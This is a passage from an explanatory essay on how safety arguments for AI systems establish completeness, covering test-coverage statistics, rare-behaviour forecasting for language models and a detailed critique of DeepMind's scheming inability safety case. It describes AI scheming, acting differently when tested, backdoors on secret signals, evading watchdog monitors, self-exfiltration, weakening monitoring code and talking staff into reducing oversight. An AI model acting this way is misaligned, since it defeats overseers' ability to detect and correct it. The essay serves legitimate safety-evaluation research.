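The last step distinguishes this method from other taxonomies by adding dimensions that incidents show were missing. Suppose all 60 buckets have enough runs, so coverage is 100%, and then two agents overwrite each other's work in the same repository. The developers add a dimension for whether a second agent is present, which doubles the number of buckets to 120. All the earlier tests had only one agent, so coverage drops to 50%.

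A falling coverage figure can therefore mean that the analysis has improved. But a team whose manager or regulator demands 95% coverage has a reason not to add a dimension that would lower the figure. The figure is much more useful for deciding what to test next than as evidence in a finished safety case, where the reader sees only the final list of dimensions.

Some of the method transfers poorly from chips and cars to AI agents. The automatic check in step 3 is straightforward for a collision, but checking whether an agent deleted the right files may require knowing what the customer meant. Long tasks are harder still because an agent that works for a week passes through many buckets, and the harm may depend on their order. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

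Developers can test how complete their denominator, the list of situations, is by comparing it with incidents that occurred after they wrote it. Suppose the shuttle has 20 incidents in its first year. If only 12 fit an existing bucket, the other eight were missing from the list, and even 100% coverage would not have included them. If nine of the 12 fell into buckets that the developers had marked as covered, the list was adequate there but the tests were too easy.

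## Estimating the risk from situations never seen in testing

Developers can calculate a failure rate without a list of situations, which a coverage percentage needs as its denominator. If they run a system in a random sample of real use and count the failures, the count includes failures in situations nobody thought of. Roadworks that send traffic into the shuttle's lane will turn up in the sample about as often as they do on the route, whether or not they are in the hazard log. Developers can therefore estimate the risk from situations missing from the case list, provided the sample resembles real use.

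### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose the coding agent completes *n* randomly chosen tasks without a failure, and its true failure rate is *p* per task. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make the record very unlikely, so the developers rule out every rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

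Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 clean runs, this bound is 0.03%. If customers use the agent a million times a day, the tests haven't ruled out 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the developers would need 3 million clean runs to bring the bound down to one failure a day. A single failure in the 10,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.047%.

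The same arithmetic applies to distances. In the emergency-brake example from ISO 21448, the acceptable rate was one collision per 2 million km. It takes about 6 million km without a collision caused by false braking to show, with 95% confidence, that such collisions are rarer than this.

The bound holds only if each run is an independent random draw from real use, the testers notice every failure, and the system stays the same from the first run to the last. Testers can easily miss a coding agent's failure, because somebody may discover only months later that it deleted the wrong file.

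### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers met the limits of this method decades ago. *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) explains the origin of their best-known target, about one failure in a billion hours for each software system that could cause a catastrophe. A thousand aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 100 million hours. If each has ten such systems, the systems run for about a billion hours in total.

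A billion hours is 114,000 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three times that long without a failure. Testers can run many copies at once, but a thousand test rigs would need 114 years to reach even one billion hours. Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure rate of about one in 10,000.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published another classic statement of the limit that year. Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around the limit. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, but these still needed too much testing.

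The other approach was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Two versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together only once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent. But testing whether joint failures are that rare takes about 300 million hours, so the developers still need the lengthy testing they were trying to avoid. Separate teams may also overlook the same situation, just as two hazard analysts may.

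Aviation authorities accept aircraft software based on reviews, analysis and a careful development process, as set out in the objectives of DO-178C. But counting the objectives a team has met doesn't produce a failure rate.

### Combining prior confidence with a clean record

Bayesian statistics can combine the two kinds of evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, a belief about the failure rate before testing, and updates it on the test results. The answer can depend heavily on the prior. If every failure rate seems equally plausible before testing, then after *n* hours without a failure there is about an even chance of getting through the next *n* hours. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Derek Jones, 2020) quotes an engineer on a mailing list who gives a matching rule of thumb from a paper by Littlewood. By that rule, a shuttle that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure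 would have a 50% chance of failing in the next 1,000.

Few assessors can honestly state a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them only for a partial one and then assumes the worst about everything they left open. Here is how this could work for the shuttle:

1. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the collision rate is at most one in 10 million trips.
2. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that it is at most one in a million.
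3. The method looks for the prior that fits the first statement and makes the final confidence as low as possible. This prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10 million and the other 10% just above one in a million.
4. Updating this prior on clean trips gives 95% confidence after about 830,000 trips.

The 3/*n* bound would require 3 million trips. The comparison is rough, because a 95% confidence level in classical statistics isn't a 95% degree of belief. With only 50% prior confidence, the conservative method would require about 3.3 million trips, so prior knowledge this weak doesn't reduce the number of trips needed.

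*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a version of this method to autonomous vehicles, for which road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. It finds that prior knowledge can help substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield and colleagues) similarly concludes that prior knowledge could make the required testing feasible.

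The worst-case prior in step 3 assumes that a bad shuttle is only slightly worse than the target, because doubts about a slightly unsafe shuttle take far longer to remove than doubts about a very unsafe one. If the prior instead gave the 10% a collision rate of one in 100 trips, 1,000 clean trips would raise the assessor's confidence above 99.99%, since a shuttle that bad would almost certainly have crashed by then. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that a naive attempt to be conservative can lead to over-optimism, and choosing this more pessimistic-looking prior is one way that can happen.

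The method also doesn't avoid the completeness problem, because the assessor's 90% probably comes largely from the design and the hazard analysis. If the analysis omits the roadworks, the assessor was too confident at the start, and the calculation carries that mistake into the final figure.

Another difficulty is that test runs may not be independent. A thousand shuttle trips in two dry weeks are much weaker evidence than a thousand trips spread over a year. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative approach to correlated runs by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed.

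Software updates are also a problem, because a clean record supports a claim only about the version tested. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over from its vehicles. They thought such models could help in planning tests, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* explains why extrapolating the trend in takeovers is unsuitable for safety claims. Bloomfield and colleagues say that every software version needs some road testing of its own. If a developer replaces its language model every few months, each version has only a short record.

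### Estimating the share of unseen types

When tests reveal failures, how often the same types recur helps indicate how many remain unseen. There are probably few common types left to find if the same three keep recurring, but many more if nearly every failure is of a new type.

The missing mass is the probability that the next observation belongs to a type never seen before. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it during the Second World War, while working on the German Enigma ciphers. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives the estimate in its simplest form:

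missing mass ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose that in 10,000 runs of the coding agent, 40 types of failure each occurred once and others occurred more often. The estimated chance that the next run shows a new type of failure is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%.

This works because any of the 10,000 runs could have come last. A run in that position would have shown a new type of failure only if no other run had shown that type, which is true of exactly 40 runs. If the runs are random draws from the same source, the next run should have about a 40 in 10,000 chance of showing a new type.

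At a million uses a day, 0.4% means about 4,000 runs on the first day with a type of failure that testing never showed. The estimate doesn't reveal how many types those are. They could be 40 types that each occur once in 10,000 runs, or 4,000 types that each occur once in a million. (Capture-recapture, by contrast, estimates a number of hazards and says nothing about their frequency.)

The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort failures into types. If "deletes the wrong file" is one type, it may occur 30 times and add nothing to the estimate. If reviewers distinguish files deleted through a link, through a script and through a misread folder name, some of these types may occur only once, which raises the estimate. The developers should therefore choose the types before they see the results.

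If the tests reveal no failures, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic, since the 3/*n* bound still allows a risk of up to 0.03%. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) avoids this problem for fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software. Instead of failures, the tester counts kinds of program behaviour, such as newly reached branches, which are plentiful even in a test without errors. If an error would count as a new kind of behaviour, the chance of finding a first error can't exceed the chance of finding new behaviour. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of new behaviour therefore gives an upper bound on the remaining risk.

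The bound covers only errors that the fuzzer could in principle find. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) defines the risk as the probability that an attacker discovers a vulnerability that the assessor missed, assuming the attacker's resources and fuzzer are no better than the assessor's.

OpenAI has used a related calculation for a language model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked whether GPT-5.4 had any new type of misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT use. They assumed that their automated audit would find any type that occurred at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 responses. A type with a rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average in such a sample, and at least ten times with 99.5% probability. If there were at most ten new types, they could be 95% confident of finding every type at or above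 that rate.

The audit found none. At a million uses a day, though, a type of misbehaviour just below the threshold would still occur about 28 times a day. The result also depends on the audit working as well as Williams and colleagues assumed. Their evidence is that it would have found one earlier misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They acknowledge that one relatively common behaviour is limited evidence.

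### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

All these estimates treat a run as either a failure or a success. A language model's answers are partly random, so testers can learn more about each query by repeating it many times. If a model complies with a dangerous request in three of 10,000 trials and refuses in the rest, the query has an elicitation probability of about 0.03%, and a single trial would almost certainly have produced a refusal.

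Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, use these probabilities to predict what will happen with far more queries than they test:

1. Draw some queries, say 1,000, from the kind of use in question.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each.
3. Take the ten highest and fit a curve to how the probability rises as one looks at rarer queries.
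4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. With the shape that Jones and colleagues assume, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. With invented figures, it could look like this:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
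|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001%, or 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2%, or about 10⁻²·⁷ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7%, or about 10⁻¹·⁸ | Forecast |

No tested query had more than a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. The exponent of that probability shrinks by a third at each step of the forecast, which gives a chance of about one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

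Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries and the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate that directly without repeated sampling. For comparison, they fitted a simpler statistical curve to all the tested queries instead of only the top ten. The typical errors, converted here from logarithms into factors, were:

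| Quantity forecast | Their method | Simpler curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 50× | 250× |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6× to 7× | 2,000× to 11,000× |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20× | 320× |

Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten. If this figure and the average error of 50× describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler curve. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

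In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the key information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether some query would produce that information more than half the time. They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast whether any would lead the model to choose an answer that involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has a real task.

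A large deployment can be risky even if each query is unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The largest test extrapolated by about three orders of magnitude, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. Nobody has checked whether the curve keeps its shape at that scale, and a forecast from ten data points is sensitive to which queries were sampled. A more basic limit for a coverage argument is that developers have to name a behaviour before they can measure its elicitation probability, so the method can forecast how often a known harm will occur but can't reveal a harm missing from the list.

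### Making rare failures common and correcting for it

If a model gives a harmful answer to a query once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs tens of thousands of samples to get a decent estimate of that rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal activations so that it complies more readily, samples answers from this unsafe version, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

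Suppose 50 out of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model would have been a thousand times less likely to write each of them. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 0.01%. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also show how misleading it can be to test only one answer per query. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 random samples per request was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

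Small changes in wording mattered just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, one paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A test that includes only one phrasing of each request can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk, even if the list of requests is complete.

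They then used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. However, the split was random and every request had 25 paraphrases, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new wordings of requests already in the 30%. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior using only the model's answers. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. To estimate how often answers exceed a very high length limit, for example, it could run 100 random prompts, keep the ten with the longest answers, and generate variations until it has 100 prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest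 of those ten. If it does this twice and 15 of the final 100 answers exceed the limit, the estimated probability is 10% × 10% × 15%, or 0.15%.

Eshra and colleagues applied this method to excessively long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found severe cases in all of them with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the method builds its prompts by using a separate language model to convert random numbers into words, so they present the results as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

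Another line of research uses the model's internals. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave small language models inputs from a precisely defined distribution and tried to estimate how often a particular word would be the most likely output. One method searched for inputs that produce the word and corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced. The other recorded activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from their distribution, without needing to find an input that produces the word. Both methods outperformed random sampling, and the search method performed better than extrapolation.

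In principle, the second approach could help check completeness by detecting a risk that no test has triggered. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied it for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest words, searching the inputs often found nothing, so the estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method avoids this by splitting each recorded activation into two parts and recombining the parts across recordings, so that 10,000 recordings give 100 million combinations. But this assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be, so the method tends to overestimate the risk.

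Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves through activations in steps much as Eshra and colleagues' method moves through prompts, was less biased. It beat the recombination method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third when over- and underestimates counted equally. The recombination method could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, and an assessor deciding on deployment would probably prefer the recombination method's errors too. So far, though, the rare event in these experiments is one word from a very small model. No one has shown that activations can predict the probability of a quite different kind of event, such as a system deleting the customer's only copy of the sales records.

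### When deployment differs from testing

All of these methods assume that situations in deployment come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose that a share *s* of the agent's future tasks are of a kind that the tests never included. The agent could fail all of those tasks even if it passed every test, so the bound on its overall failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 3/*n* + *s*. After 10,000 runs without a failure, a 1% share of new tasks raises the bound from 0.03% to 1.03%, and more tests of the old kind could not bring it below 1%.

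Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much ordinary use changes between one model and the next. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used these counts to predict the new model's behaviour after release, then compared the predictions with what it did in real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the outcomes.

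Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst was for calculator hacking, which the simulation predicted in 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. That error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×, so changes in what users wrote mattered little. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, but the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially.

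These were successive models in one series, used for similar purposes a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that the results don't show robustness to a sudden, large change in what a model can do. They also left business customers, file attachments and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) out of this comparison. When public conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced recent ones, the average error rose from 1.75× to 2.44×.

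Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. Once that model had access to the original code and past tool responses, another model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones.

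Realism also matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption. If the coding agent leaks passwords only when a web page contains one particular sentence, the failure rate in ordinary use may be one in 100 million. An attacker who discovers the sentence can put it on a page and cause the failure every time. Even an attacker whose method works only once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues make forecasts for attackers who draw queries from a fixed source, but they say that real attackers may adapt to the model.

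Testing can miss rare, extremely harmful events even if it matches deployment perfectly. Suppose one run of the coding agent in 100 causes $100 of damage, and one in 10 million destroys a database worth $100 million. The common failure costs $1 per run on average, and the rare one $10. In 10,000 tests, the common failure would occur about 100 times, while the rare one would have a 0.1% chance of occurring. The developers could estimate the smaller risk well, but they would almost certainly see no sign of the larger one.

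Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for this, as in importance sampling. This helps if developers can tell which conversations are risky. If they can't, they may do better to limit the possible damage, for instance by giving an agent access only to a copy of a database.

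## How safety cases for frontier models argue that their threats are complete

Developers can't measure how often a frontier model causes a catastrophe if it has never caused one. They mostly argue as engineers do about hazards, by listing the ways a catastrophe could happen and showing that the model can't or won't cause one in any of those ways. They need several more lists to get from a catastrophe to a test that somebody can run, and each of those lists can be incomplete.

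### From unacceptable outcomes to test tasks

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out an influential framework for such arguments. It adapts methods like FMEA and has six steps:

1. Describe the whole system (the models, the other software and the people) and where the developer wants to deploy it.
2. Replace "the system won't cause a catastrophe" with specific unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) leaving the company's servers.
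3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the weights without an AI system's help.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as a model and the classifier that monitors its outputs.
5. Show that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Show that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

Steps 2 and 4 are splits into cases, so both need the covering condition. Step 6 is needed because some harms arise only from combinations, like the wet road and the full shuttle.

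The simplest way to complete step 5 is an inability argument. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists strategies for causing each outcome. For each strategy it designs a proxy task, which is a safer test that the model should pass if it could carry out the strategy. Clymer and colleagues give these examples:

| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a bioweapon | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Answer more than half of a set of related questions correctly |
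| AI systems acquire destructive power by themselves | They copy themselves across the internet and earn money | Open an account on a marketplace for small online jobs |
| AI systems steal the weights of a more powerful, misaligned model | They break into the company's servers over the network | Find weaknesses in a login system from a list of information |

If the model fails a proxy task, that is evidence that it cannot carry out one particular strategy. In the third row, the model might instead persuade an employee to copy the weights, which the login test does not measure.

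Clymer and colleagues accept that "red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors", so they ask for less than a complete list. The red team should be "sufficiently competitive" at finding strategies, compared with the people and AI systems that might cause harm. To show this, a developer has to identify who might attack, what resources they have and how motivated they are.

This standard is more realistic but still demanding. Attackers can keep looking for strategies after the red team's test ends, for as long as the model is available. They may also use better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of safety by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the tasks. A model that can't find a flaw in a simple login page probably can't break into a server by some unlisted technique either. But the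 margin doesn't help with strategies that need different skills, such as persuading the employee.

The same problem affects arguments that a model is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI agent monitored by several "watchdog" models and list five reasons why they might all fail at once. The models might make the same mistake, the agent might outwit the watchdogs, a jailbreak might affect all the models, somebody might have trained them to misbehave on a secret signal, or they might be deliberately waiting for a good moment to misbehave. If developers can rule out the first four, they only have to show that the models aren't waiting. Clymer and colleagues call their list "likely incomplete" and rate such arguments as moderately strong at most, partly because it's hard to know whether a list includes every threat.

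### What it means for a capability to be necessary

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail how to get from threats to tests. Threat modelling should produce a graph of capabilities and how they depend on each other, though in practice evaluators usually don't draw one. Evaluators then choose tasks that measure the capabilities, run them, and combine the results into a probability that the model can cause the harm.

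Two of the assumptions behind this procedure are about completeness:

- **Capability set completeness:** the graph includes every relevant capability that could let the system cause harm in its setting.
- **Task suite completeness:** the tasks cover every capability in the graph, or else failure on the existing tasks strongly predicts failure on the missing ones.

A developer can check much of the second assumption by looking through the graph for capabilities without a task, but there is no such check for the first. Balesni and colleagues recommend investing in threat modelling, consulting a diverse set of experts and updating the graph regularly, but they acknowledge that "there is no agreed upon procedure to ensure completeness of threat modeling".

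Some gaps in the graph matter more than others. Suppose the developers worry that the coding agent will send a customer's passwords to an outside server. They decide that, to do this, it would have to find the passwords, get past a network filter and hide the transfer from the logs. Forgetting to list "find the passwords" doesn't weaken their argument, because an agent that can't get past the filter still fails.

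The dangerous mistake is to list a capability as necessary when it isn't. If developers assume that an agent must hide its actions from the logs to leak passwords, they may conclude that the passwords are safe when tests show that it can't hide anything. But the agent could leak them openly, or avoid the filter by putting them in a public repository that it has permission to edit. The claim that an agent needs a capability therefore covers every possible route to the harm, including routes that the developers haven't thought of.

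In their proposed scheming inability argument, Balesni and colleagues assume that a model can't cause harm by scheming unless it can recognise that its overseers have opposing goals and then decide to play along, evade them or change their minds. They also describe a possible exception, in which a malicious person or another AI system trains the model to carry out a harmful plan that it couldn't have devised itself.

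Balesni and colleagues suggest organising the whole safety case as a product of three probabilities: that the model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that this leads to an unacceptable outcome. With invented figures of 20%, 10% and 5%, the risk is 0.1%. The three probabilities describe stages of one threat, so their product doesn't account for any other. They deliberately leave out misuse by people, and they describe their list of seven scheming scenarios as non-exhaustive.

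### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind in 2025, in a paper by Phuong and colleagues. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes it, the argument is:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using it.
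2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The first premise is the coverage claim. If it is true, developers don't have to list every route to severe harm, because they can block all of them by showing that one capability is missing. If some routes need less, the conclusion depends on which capability the model lacks:

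| What the route requires | Model lacks only stealth | Model lacks only awareness | Model lacks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Only stealth | Blocked | Open | Blocked |
| Only awareness | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Neither | Open | Open | Open |

The reviewers give an example for each of the middle rows: a model without situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its prompt, and a model without stealth might talk employees into reducing oversight. They recommend that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both capabilities, which would rule out the cases in these two rows. DeepMind tested for both, so it already has some evidence for this stronger claim. However, no test of stealth or situational awareness can rule out the case in the last row.

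DeepMind's support for the first premise is thin. For situational awareness, DeepMind cites expert consensus and two sources. According to the reviewers, one source supports the view that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The other also discusses failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers score its work.

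On stealth, DeepMind argues by analogy with employees that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be equally skilled to succeed. The argument's diagram labels the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting the claim.

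The second premise rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers think the eleven amount to about three distinct tests. DeepMind's own account of situational awareness has three parts (knowing relevant facts, using them and seeking new information), and the safety case includes no argument that the tests cover all three, which is a gap in task suite completeness. The reviewers rate the results as moderate evidence that the model doesn't show the tested behaviour, but only weak evidence that it lacks the capabilities that would matter in deployment.

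DeepMind itself names many defeaters, including these:

- A model might have some other superhuman ability, such as writing code that people can't follow, and escape oversight that way.
- It might act faster than its overseers.
- It might have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee and so need less stealth.
- Companies might oversee AI systems less strictly than staff, because strict oversight is expensive or there is too much AI-written code to review.
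- The tests might be too hard or too specific, and the human scores used for comparison are few and noisy.

The first four defeaters are reasons to doubt the coverage claim itself, because each describes a way to cause harm with less stealth than the first premise requires. DeepMind calls its defeaters important but expects the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it does not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk is acceptable.

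### Routes that the safety case leaves out

The review team had six members, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, and looked for routes to severe harm that DeepMind's premise excludes. In three of their scenarios, stealth and situational awareness would help the model but aren't necessary:

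- A safety researcher runs a test with a privileged account and open internet access by mistake. The agent collects passwords and sets itself up outside the company.
- A coding agent changes the settings of a live service. A colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and under normal load it brings down Google Cloud for customers such as hospitals and airlines.
- An agent that looks for security flaws writes a patch that passes the tests but contains a new flaw, which attackers find.

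The last two could happen even if the model is well aligned but makes a mistake. DeepMind's paper is mostly about severe harm through scheming, so they could reasonably be considered out of scope. But the top-level claim, which doesn't mention scheming, is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", and a misaligned model can make honest mistakes too.

In another route, a model that helps write DeepMind's monitoring software could weaken it slightly, and a more capable successor could exploit the weakness months later. A safety case about one model in one deployment can easily miss this. The reviewers think a model would probably need situational awareness to weaken the software deliberately, but generally wouldn't need stealth, because people can't closely check so much AI-written code.

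The broader risk categories that the threat models fall under also leave gaps. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, evaluates capabilities for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. The reviewers point out that it doesn't cover combinations, such as a malicious user working with a scheming model. It also leaves out mistakes and risks from many interacting agents, both of which DeepMind had discussed in another paper. As an example of the multi-agent risk, a company might give each copy of a model access to only a few systems, while the copies together can reach nearly everything. Outsiders can easily find such omissions by comparing a developer's list of risks with its other publications.

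The reviewers also looked for the documents that engineers normally produce before they write a safety case. DeepMind's paper describes three threat models: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers call these a useful starting point but found no hazard log with causes, consequences and severity ratings, no sign of a recognised hazard analysis method, and no argument that the list is complete.

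The paper also did not describe the deployed system. The reviewers therefore wrote their own description, with eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind's tests examined only one, the language model itself. The others include the prompt, the memory, the tools, the monitors and the people in charge. Some of these can supply what the model lacks. For example, a prompt can include information about where the model is running, and the software that coordinates the model's actions can combine steps that each look harmless to a monitor.

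The reviewers brainstormed their list of routes and developed four of them in detail. The list is good evidence that DeepMind's threat models were incomplete, but it can't show how many routes both groups missed.

### How much the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures prove

The reviewers cite two accidents to challenge the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got through the normal controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

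DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss doesn't meet their own threshold, because it was less than half of the $1 billion. Even the CrowdStrike outage might not count under a definition that DeepMind uses elsewhere, "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

Both examples were also accidents, so nobody had anything to hide. A misaligned model trying to cause an outage would have to get a harmful change approved and would probably disguise it as a mistake. That takes some stealth, but perhaps not much. The examples therefore cast serious doubt on DeepMind's requirement of "top human-level" stealth, but less doubt on the idea that a schemer needs some stealth.

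The reviewers briefly mention a case that seems closer to scheming, in which the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 on positions that one of its traders had deliberately concealed. The loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold, and the trader was an ordinary employee under ordinary oversight. DeepMind could reply that he was unusually good at avoiding the bank's controls, but it would then have to define "top human-level" precisely enough to say whether he qualifies.

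A defender of the safety case could also argue that these failures are rare among all the changes companies make. That wouldn't justify the word "cannot", but it might support a claim that severe harm is very unlikely. Whether it does depends on what happens after a failed attempt. As Clymer and colleagues point out, a developer that catches an AI system trying to cause a catastrophe can withdraw the system before it tries again.

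Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and the developer withdraws the model the first time it recognises an attempt as deliberate. If it recognises half of all attempts, a model that keeps trying has about a 0.02% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If the attempts look so much like ordinary bugs that the developer recognises only one in 1,000, the chance rises to about 9%. The accidents are worrying mainly because they show how much damage such an ordinary-looking bug can do.

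The missing documents matter less if DeepMind meant the safety case as research, because a research paper doesn't need a hazard log. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the later version of the Frontier Safety Framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the standards of a deployment decision. The weakness in the first premise matters either way, because anyone who reuses the argument will inherit it.

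DeepMind clarified the top-level claim for the reviewers before they began, and it later had a chance to comment on a draft of their review. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing an argument explicit enough to criticise, and they regard most of the gaps as typical of the field.

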